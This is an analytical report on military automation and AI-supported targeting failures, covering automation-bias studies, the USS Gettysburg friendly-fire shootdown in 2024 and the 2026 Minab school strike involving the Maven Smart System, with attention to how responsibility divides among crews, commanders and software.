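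The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the cadet trials probably include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test used AI advice, so about 524 cadet trials should have included it, which is close to the published total of 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers do acknowledge that confidence in a first answer may explain some of the refusals to switch.

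The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the source had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). This was sensible, and it suggests that telling crews how reliable a system is can affect how far they trust it. Patriot crews had no such guidance about misclassified tracks.

It is less certain that military training explains the difference between the groups. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. They also got 77% correct during practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but other causes are still possible. The test also measured only one kind of automation bias, since it had no cases where people could fail to act because the machine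 gave no alert.

Other research suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts work on realistic tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the task. Three of the nine tested experts on work they did in their jobs, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. None of the studies tested crews under fire, so they are weak evidence of how an expert would react to a missile symbol with a minute to decide.

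Together with the cadet results, this suggests that automation bias varies with skill, stakes and what people know about the machine, all of which an army can influence, rather than being a fixed human weakness. None of these experiments tested people whose instructors had taught them to trust the system, as the Patriot crews' instructors had.

### Is "human error" the right label?

One way to test the label is to ask whether another trained crew would have done the same. In the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, two Patriot batteries and their coordination centre all took the jet for a missile, which suggests a shared cause rather than one careless operator. The comparison is less favourable to Vincennes. The crew of Sides recognised an airliner with less capable equipment, and an officer aboard Vincennes told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. But Sides was not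 in a gunfight, and the Airbus was not flying straight at it. Its crew's success shows that the available data were good enough for a calm crew.

Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell people to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions higher up, not in the operator's bias. Doctrine that demands trust, as Patriot's did, is a clearer example of this than a poor display.

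The display hid the trend in the Airbus's altitude. This was a specification failure that contributed to the accident, but Rogers's chief air-warfare adviser still had the means to catch the mistake. The adviser's console showed the plane's height, and in Crist's view a quick look would have revealed that it was rising.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents, and uses Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as cases. It also describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. An inquiry that stops at human error can miss such problems even when the crew did make mistakes.

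### The case for holding people responsible

There is also a good case for holding individuals to account. Crews exist partly to catch what the equipment misses, so a bad display or bad doctrine should not always excuse them. Crist decided to issue a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer who had passed on increasingly frantic reports without checking them. Crowe opposed the letter, arguing that the officer's performance was not culpable and that publicity would turn a private lesson into a punishment, and the defence secretary withdrew it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe stressed that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft was not part of the attack.

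This is a reasonable defence of a decision that Rogers had to make in less than a minute. He also held fire when the aircraft passed 20 miles, the range at which the crew had said they would engage, because no radar emissions confirmed that it was an F-14. But the defence does not cover the choices that shaped what Rogers heard. He had moved the ship's best air-warfare officer to the seat beside the captain and also given that officer radio duties, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of the ship's own air picture. Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

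Responsibility for Patriot extends beyond the crew to the people who approved its software, training and doctrine. If an inquiry finds a specification failure, the questions are for them rather than the crew. Hawley's account suggests that the Army was slow to ask those questions even after three aircrew had died. In its request for approval to release Patriot's next major software upgrade, the Army mostly ignored the human-performance problems that had just reappeared in testing.

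## What did the Navy find when one of its cruisers shot down its own fighter in 2024?

The US Navy found faults in the ship's equipment, its crew and the command above it, and put most of the blame on the captain. Early on 22 December 2024 local time (late on 21 December UTC), the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea when it mistook two F/A-18F fighters from its own carrier strike group for anti-ship cruise missiles. It destroyed one, narrowly missed the other and targeted a third jet without firing. Nobody died. Gettysburg had the same Aegis combat system as USS Vincennes. In 1988, the system on Vincennes recorded an airliner correctly, but the crew misreported it. On Gettysburg, some of the equipment was failing, and the sailors on watch believed that it worked.

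The public gradually learned that Gettysburg had fired on more than one jet. US Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that was shot down, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). A few weeks later, Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's vice chief, as saying Gettysburg had fired on "F/A-18s". The Navy released its 152-page command investigation, with many passages blacked out, on 4 December 2025.

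### The hours before the launch

The aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December to protect shipping from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Gettysburg followed on 18 December. Its captain, Justin Hodges, also commanded air defence for the whole strike group. On 21 December the group first struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis fired back sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

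The timeline below draws on *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, in which Indian Air Force officer Dhruv Shukla analyzes the redacted report, and on the military newspaper Air Force Times. Link 16 is the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, and the E-2D Hawkeye is a radar aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off from Truman to defend the group |
| 17:11 | An E-2D takes off |
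| 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons and turn back; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Gettysburg's Link 16 returns |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands on Truman |
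| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24–23:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles, about 40 seconds apart |

The leading jet was a tanker that had been refuelling other aircraft. It had slowed to 300 knots, was descending through 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier for landing. The other jet was five nautical miles behind it, at 5,000 feet. The tanker's crew saw the launch and assumed that Gettysburg was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The trailing jet's crew saw the explosion and another launch, and lit their afterburners. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

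### Equipment that kept dropping out

Besides IFF, a ship like Gettysburg has two ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. Each aircraft broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) network combines radar data from ships and aircraft. If one of these three systems misses a friendly jet, another should still identify it, but the investigation found deficiencies in all three.

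IFF had the worst problems. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officers' log recorded an average of 11 faults a day in encrypted Mode 5. Shukla notes that equipment working as designed should have had none. Five more failures and resets followed in the last five hours before the shootdown. The crew described old IFF data staying on the screen, Mode 5 replies not appearing, and replies that did not match CEC tracks.

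Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, so the evening's long outage cannot by itself explain the mistake. The investigation also lists a problem with the position and identity messages that aircraft send over Link 16. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in Gettysburg's core interoperability system, which weakened the ship's connections to the rest of the group and affected identification, tracking and the coordination of weapons.

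Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The E-2D overhead was having trouble with its radar. The limited coverage may be why the jets appeared as new tracks at 23:23, already heading towards the ships, as missiles would.

### What the watch believed

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while Truman's aircraft were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The previous watch, which had probably dealt with the IFF resets, had not reported the last five failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required every US ship to have fully working IFF.

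The new watch also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so when the two jets appeared as "unknown" tracks, the crew knew of no friendly aircraft that they could be. This belief and the crew's mistaken trust in IFF reinforced each other. An operator who trusts IFF takes a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, and has no reason to doubt that conclusion if they think no friendly aircraft are still flying.

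The crew had some reason to expect missiles. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, in The War Zone, cites a US official who said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. But according to the Washington Times, the report says that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that these tracks were friendly. Altitude may have been one of them, since anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly much lower than 5,000 feet.

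Press accounts of the Gettysburg investigation describe a track that the ship's systems failed to mark as friendly and that people then took for a missile. They do not mention a false missile symbol like the one the Patriot crew saw in 2003. The investigators still criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The crew mostly trusted the absence of a friendly symbol, which is easier to over-trust than a label because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check it.

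### Who could have stopped the shots

Three people on Gettysburg were involved in the decision: the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer in charge of anti-air warfare. The investigation found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. It also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Crew members were confused about what the ship was shooting at and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Nobody warned the helicopter crew trying to land on Gettysburg. The flash of the launch flooded their night-vision goggles, and the ship fired again while they were still close by.

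The carrier could veto Gettysburg's decision to fire. The strike group operated by "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts on the commander's intent unless the commander countermands it. Gettysburg announced over the radio that it was "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning missiles, and did not have to wait for an answer. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed blue (friendly) tracks where the group had identified a cruise missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes.

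The investigation held that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the trailing jet. That is a demanding standard, because the two launches were only about 40 seconds apart, and in that time an officer would have had to hear of the mistake, believe it and get an order to Gettysburg. The minutes that followed are much harder to excuse, when other friendly aircraft could still have been at risk. A veto helps only if the person who holds it sees the error before the missile arrives. The cruiser's and the carrier's pictures of the sky disagreed that night, so catching the error in time required someone to be comparing them.

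### A cruiser that had been elsewhere

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. According to the report, the cruiser was with the group on 23% of flying days in the first three months of the deployment, and the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. One official on the group's staff told investigators that they would have liked a joint exercise "longer than two days", and that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

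The separation affected the plan for the night. Truman's air wing wrote an air defence brief that Hodges, the air defence commander, had not fully approved and that did not reach every unit. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone representing Hodges at the rehearsal. Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges for handing targets over between fighters and ships. When the carrier reassigned returning strike jets to air defence, Hodges was surprised and called his superiors to object.

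Shukla sees a deeper problem in how the group divided authority. An officer on Truman controlled the fighters, while Hodges controlled the missiles from Gettysburg, so each needed to know what the other was doing. That criticism is plausible, but navies split these jobs because the cruiser has better equipment for air defence and the carrier knows where its own aircraft are. The split becomes dangerous when the link between the ships is unreliable and their crews have hardly worked together, as was the case here.

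### Three official explanations

On the day of the release, the Navy gave three accounts of the same shootdown. The press summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed it to too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It did not mention IFF, Link 16 or any other equipment. The omission stands out because the same page attributed the loss of two other Truman jets on that deployment to equipment, one to a failed brake and the other to a faulty damper in the ship's arresting gear.

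The investigators focused on the captain, Hodges. They concluded that he had made the wrong decision given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. News outlets differ on the exact wording of this verdict but agree on its general meaning. The investigators also wrote that Hodges had lost track of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions outside his control, and that his team could not help him recover.

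Much depends on whether "available" information includes what Hodges should have found out or only what he had in front of him when he fired. The investigators judged him by the broader standard. He may not have known that IFF was failing at 23:24, but his ship's log recorded the faults, and the investigators held that he could have understood and dealt with both the equipment problems and his crew's lack of proficiency. That standard is fair for someone who runs a ship for months, but it is less useful for explaining what went wrong in the last two minutes, because by then he was working from a picture that several other people had also failed to correct.

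Officials who briefed reporters the same afternoon put more weight on the equipment. One said the interoperability problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting, and the Navy had found several faults in Aegis software that put their crews at risk. The Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, slightly less than the lost jet's price of about $60 million. The written summary left all this out, but secrecy can't be the reason, because the officials disclosed it to reporters.

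The IFF fault was fleet-wide, but only Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft. This suggests that something about Gettysburg mattered too, which supports the emphasis on its crew and its separation from the group. The evidence is weak, because one shootdown is a very small sample and some ships may have had fewer faults or better luck. Replacing one captain would also have left the fault in place on the other ships.

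Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation as fleet commander, gave a fourth explanation. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group, meaning the combination of poor equipment and an unpractised crew in a combat zone. Of all the official statements, this comes closest to describing how the causes worked together.

### With IFF working, with a warning, with a crew that knew

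If IFF had worked, the jets would very probably have survived, because a valid Mode 5 reply would have marked both as friendly, whatever the crew believed about who had landed. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the blog Station HYPO written before the report came out, says that CEC was down that night and that a working CEC would have removed any chance of the mistake. That is probably too strong, because one of the recorded faults was that IFF replies did not match up with CEC tracks, and CEC can hardly pass on an identity it has not received. Still, by the first test for distinguishing the two kinds of failure, this looks like a capability failure.

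If IFF had still been broken but the consoles had shown a clear warning, the crew could have distinguished a jet whose reply the ship could not read from an aircraft that sent no reply. Without a warning, the two probably look the same. A warning would also have reached a new watch even if the old one said nothing. But the previous watch had already seen and reset the fault five times in five hours, and carried on. Crews soon ignore a warning that comes on that often unless a rule goes with it, for example that while it is lit nobody fires on an unknown track without asking the carrier whether it has aircraft there. Asking takes time, and a track at 300 knots comes five nautical miles closer every minute. A real missile would be faster.

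Knowing about the fault would have helped the crew less than one might expect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the last five faults took ten minutes to clear. IFF would then have been out for 50 of the last 300 minutes, so a friendly jet arriving at a random moment would have had a one in six chance of showing no IFF response. Suppose also that a crew expects nine in ten incoming tracks to be returning jets and the rest to be missiles. Of 1,000 tracks, 150 of the 900 jets and all 100 missiles would show no response, so a track without one would be a missile only 40% of the time. A crew with those expectations should therefore hold fire and check the track.

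But Gettysburg's watch thought the jets had all landed. If a crew expects only ten of the 1,000 tracks to be friendly, then about two of the silent tracks would be jets and 990 would be missiles. Even an operator who knew all about the IFF trouble would still see silence as near-certain proof of an attack. To save the tanker, Gettysburg's crew needed to know both that IFF was unreliable and that friendly aircraft were still in the air. The carrier's crew knew the second, because the tanker had just checked in to land.

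The shootdown began with a capability failure in the IFF software. That failure led to the shootdown because the operators could not tell that the system was failing, which Arnold and Toner call an assurance failure. There was also a specification failure, though a smaller one than in the Patriot cases. The standing orders required working IFF, but according to Shukla nobody tightened the procedures for firing when it was not working, so the group kept using procedures suited to a reliable picture of the sky when its own was unreliable.

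The sailors' actions on Gettysburg also differed from those of the Patriot crews in 2003, who did what their instructors had taught them. The investigators found that the sailors had not followed procedures and had not given the backup that the Navy had trained and certified them to give. On a strict reading, these errors were capability failures. I would not apply that reading too strictly, because the investigators also found that the group had trained together too little, and certificates earned separately show little about how well two crews will work together.

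A capability failure can also prevent a fratricide. According to Business Insider, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired on a US MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Repairing only the radar would have made the next such mistake more dangerous.

### Repairs and redactions

The Navy began making changes at once. Shukla writes that the group sharply cut its flying after the shootdown, tightened its air defence procedures and re-examined its equipment. By December 2025 the Navy had added 15 training initiatives and set up an office to build the lessons of such mishaps into future training. The IFF software work was unfinished, and an official said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog across the fleet. The loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 does not show whether these changes worked,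 because CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that another US aircraft targeted it by mistake. The losses over Kuwait that March don't show this either, because Kuwaiti forces shot those aircraft down.

The Navy's redactions make it hard to tell what happened to the people involved. The Gettysburg report is the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on Truman's deployment. The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions, and Hodges's name does not appear. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, a word that can mean a dismissal or a routine handover, and the Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour.

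A senior official told reporters that the Navy had acted against "all the operators involved". The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the official's examples of possible actions, from making a sailor requalify for a watch position to proceedings under military law. The official felt no obligation to publish the results. Accounts of the shootdown by some of the aircrew had reached social media months before the report did. Investigators found that these aircrew were upset at an apparent lack of accountability and at seeing nothing done to prevent another shootdown.

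## What is known about the part AI-supported targeting played in the 2026 Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, took in that record with many others and put the site on a list of recommended targets. Nobody has reported that AI produced the incorrect listing. The reported AI-related failure is that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated records, which Palantir says was not its responsibility.

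Almost everything known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry or announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The anonymous accounts therefore deserve less weight than the findings on USS Vincennes or the British Tornado, where the investigating government published at least a summary.

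### What Maven does and where people decide

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts cope with drone footage (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, distinguishes between two things the name now covers. One is a set of computer-vision algorithms trained on large numbers of images and videos to detect objects such as vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, which brings feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text together on one screen.

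Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, writes that users plan strikes on that screen by clicking and dragging, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. The system can suggest targets and help compare ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record", and Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

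Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps Maven and other software identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Both may describe the same process, since an officer can turn a point of interest into a target.

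Pentagon officials insist that commanders decide whether to strike, and that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own. For a fixed site such as the one in Minab, people also do most of the work before that decision. According to Albergotti's sources, the compound was probably on a list that the US has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. This was the software best able to spot a change at the school, but it would have run only if a reviewer was already suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

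In air-defence cases such as those involving Patriot, the crew watches a track that the radar keeps updating, so a jet's height or speed can contradict a wrong label. The planners of the Minab strike instead had a database record, which stays the same until somebody edits it.

### The strike and the number of dead

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that two cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (OHCHR, 2026) cited a reported 168 deaths. In May, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put the figure at about 180.

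Reported death tolls may differ partly because AP and CNN read the same Iranian source differently. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites Iranian state media for a total of 168 dead. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total. AP notes that nobody has produced a final count.

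The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the neighbouring base. If that is right, the missiles worked, and the failure happened before launch.

### How the record stayed wrong

Air Force Times reports that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Several organisations have since used satellite images to date the changes at the site. The Washington Post's dates below come from a story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg's come from a detailed summary of its reporting, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

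| Date | What happened | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall went up between the school and the base | Amnesty International |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school got separate entrances | Washington Post |
| By 2017 | A play area appeared on Google Earth | Washington Post |
| 2018 | An image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Bloomberg |
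| 2019 | A US analyst noticed changes and logged them | Bloomberg |
| 2022 | New walls separated a medical clinic from the other buildings | Washington Post |

The 2019 note never reached the people who planned the strike because the analyst had entered it in a tool that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder, which draws on a Los Angeles Times article, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the "target coding" still labelled the school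 as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command.

Outdated imagery, which most accounts blame for the strike, may explain less than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, entrances, pitch and painted playground were all there by 2018. If both dates are right, the planners' pictures probably showed a school, and a newer image would have helped only if somebody had checked it for signs of one. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

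Cohen reports a more serious failure. CNN's sources said that, in the rush to supply targets, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases for "expediency", even though the warnings were that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that CNN had three sources and that the warnings to re-verify old intelligence were repeated.

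US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for extra confirmation. There were also fewer people to check targets. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risk to them, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to Torpey, Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the Minab site. If ten people had spent a single 12-hour day on 1,000 targets, each target would have received about seven minutes of one person's time, compared with 43 seconds if one person had done all the work. However, a team could have started weeks earlier, because planners had most of the list long before the war.

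### The UN mission and the Pentagon

Two bodies have investigated the strike, but only the UN mission, a group of independent experts chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, has published. Its September 2026 report found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. (EconoTimes quotes a different charge from the mission, making a civilian object the object of an attack.) Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission meant that the building was the aim point, not that commanders knew children were inside. It found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went "beyond mere negligence". It identified the mental element as recklessness, meaning that those responsible knew of a substantial risk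 and went ahead.

That finding depends on what commanders knew, so CNN's report of bypassed warnings, if true, strongly supports it. If the only fault had been a note in an unconnected tool, negligence would be a more natural description. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, mostly by attacking the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, rather than disputing the evidence on Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar legal view in March, arguing that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

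The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. It assigned a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a first version in April. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

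According to Cohen, by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years. CNN's other sources said that the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviews while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Patriot units had likewise not shared their warnings about false tracks before the 2003 shootdowns.

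### Did people or AI cause the strike?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, an error that Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make. After investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-crunching programs were responsible, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

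In September, officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Maven was one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

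The March and September accounts are compatible. In March the officials explained that people were responsible for the false label getting into the database and staying there. In September they explained that nobody caught it partly because of misplaced trust in software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, has made both points. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and told Semafor that over-reliance on machine output could lead to "short-circuiting critical human review".

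All of these sources have an interest in how the strike is explained. Palantir has a contract to protect, and several former senior officers now work for it. Officials can spread the blame by pointing at software, and a commander who bypassed a warning has reason to say the program was misunderstood. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a person made the final decision, but he was giving an outside opinion. His claim also leaves the software's role largely unsettled, because the Patriot crews of 2003 made the final decision too.

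### Whose job was the missing check?

According to Palantir, users relied on Maven for a check it was never meant to perform. If so, Maven would have recommended the school even if it had worked perfectly, and the strike was not a capability failure in Maven.

The instruction to attack Revolutionary Guard bases did not cover a school, and the planners hit one because a database record was wrong. The intelligence system that supplied Maven therefore had a capability failure, like a radar that misreads a jet's height. But outdated records were a known problem. According to The Decoder, some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. A sound procedure has to allow for such records, just as it has to allow for transponders that are known to break. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A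 former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. A procedure that allows a strike based on a years-old label without a fresh check is a specification failure.

The expectation that Maven would check for stale records may have begun in procurement. If the Pentagon never asked for such a check, Palantir built what the Pentagon ordered, but the specification was wrong. In Boehm's terms, the product would pass verification but fail validation. If the contract did ask for the check, Palantir failed to deliver it, and this would be a capability failure instead. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That only partly supports Palantir, because a program can show users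 when a record was last checked without having to keep the record correct.

Users could easily have missed the difference, because when the screen shows no warning, a target that has passed a check looks the same as one that nobody has checked. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are wrong. If the software catches nine of them, one mistake remains among the unflagged targets. If it checks nothing, all ten remain, but a user who believes in the check still expects one. Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem when it trusted the absence of a friendly symbol from an IFF system that was failing. In Minab, the problem could have arisen without any malfunction. Arnold and Toner's term "assurance failure" fits both cases, since people could not tell what the system was doing.

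Who is responsible for that belief depends on where it came from. The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the software, but nobody has reported that Maven users were taught to rely on it to catch old records. They may have assumed that a system able to summarise documents would also notice their dates. That would be a human error, but Central Command could have corrected it with one sentence in a training course or one test with a deliberately outdated record.

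On present evidence, the strike looks mainly like a specification failure in the targeting procedure, triggered by an old and foreseeable data error. The main reason for doubt is CNN's report that the databases warned of out-of-date records and senior commanders overrode the warnings. If that report is right, a check already existed, and adding another to Maven might have changed nothing. The expectation that Maven would flag problems could still have mattered if it made overriding the database warnings feel safe, but no published account links that expectation to the overrides.

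### What Central Command has changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

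These changes directly address the reported failures and show that Palantir could build the missing check within months, but they do not prove that it was obliged to give the Pentagon one earlier. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a false label that it catches may remain there for other programs to use. The new check also makes the old expectation partly true, which could encourage people to rely on it more. Nobody has published how many bad records the check misses, and without that figure a commander cannot know how far to trust the record of an unflagged target.

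### Does AI support reduce civilian harm?

The argument that AI-supported targeting protects civilians rests mainly on what AI could do. Software can compare every target with current images, maps and business listings, which no staff could do by hand for 1,000 sites. Even a simple search would have turned up the Minab school. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones overall. The evidence for military AI is weaker, because developers of self-driving cars can count crashes per mile, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for AI-supported strikes. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the argument. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November the company was making civilian protection a focus of its pitch.

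Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the US introduced Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against any claim that early Maven made strikes much safer, but it is poor evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used the algorithms is classified, and other things about a campaign can change at the same time.

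A 2019 US raid in Barisha, Syria, shows how AI can contribute to harm. According to Shabibi, who draws on a book by Katrina Manson, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is true, the algorithm worked as intended, because there was a vehicle. But detecting a vehicle doesn't show whose side its passengers are on, and the better a system is at detection, the more often people have to make that judgment in a hurry.

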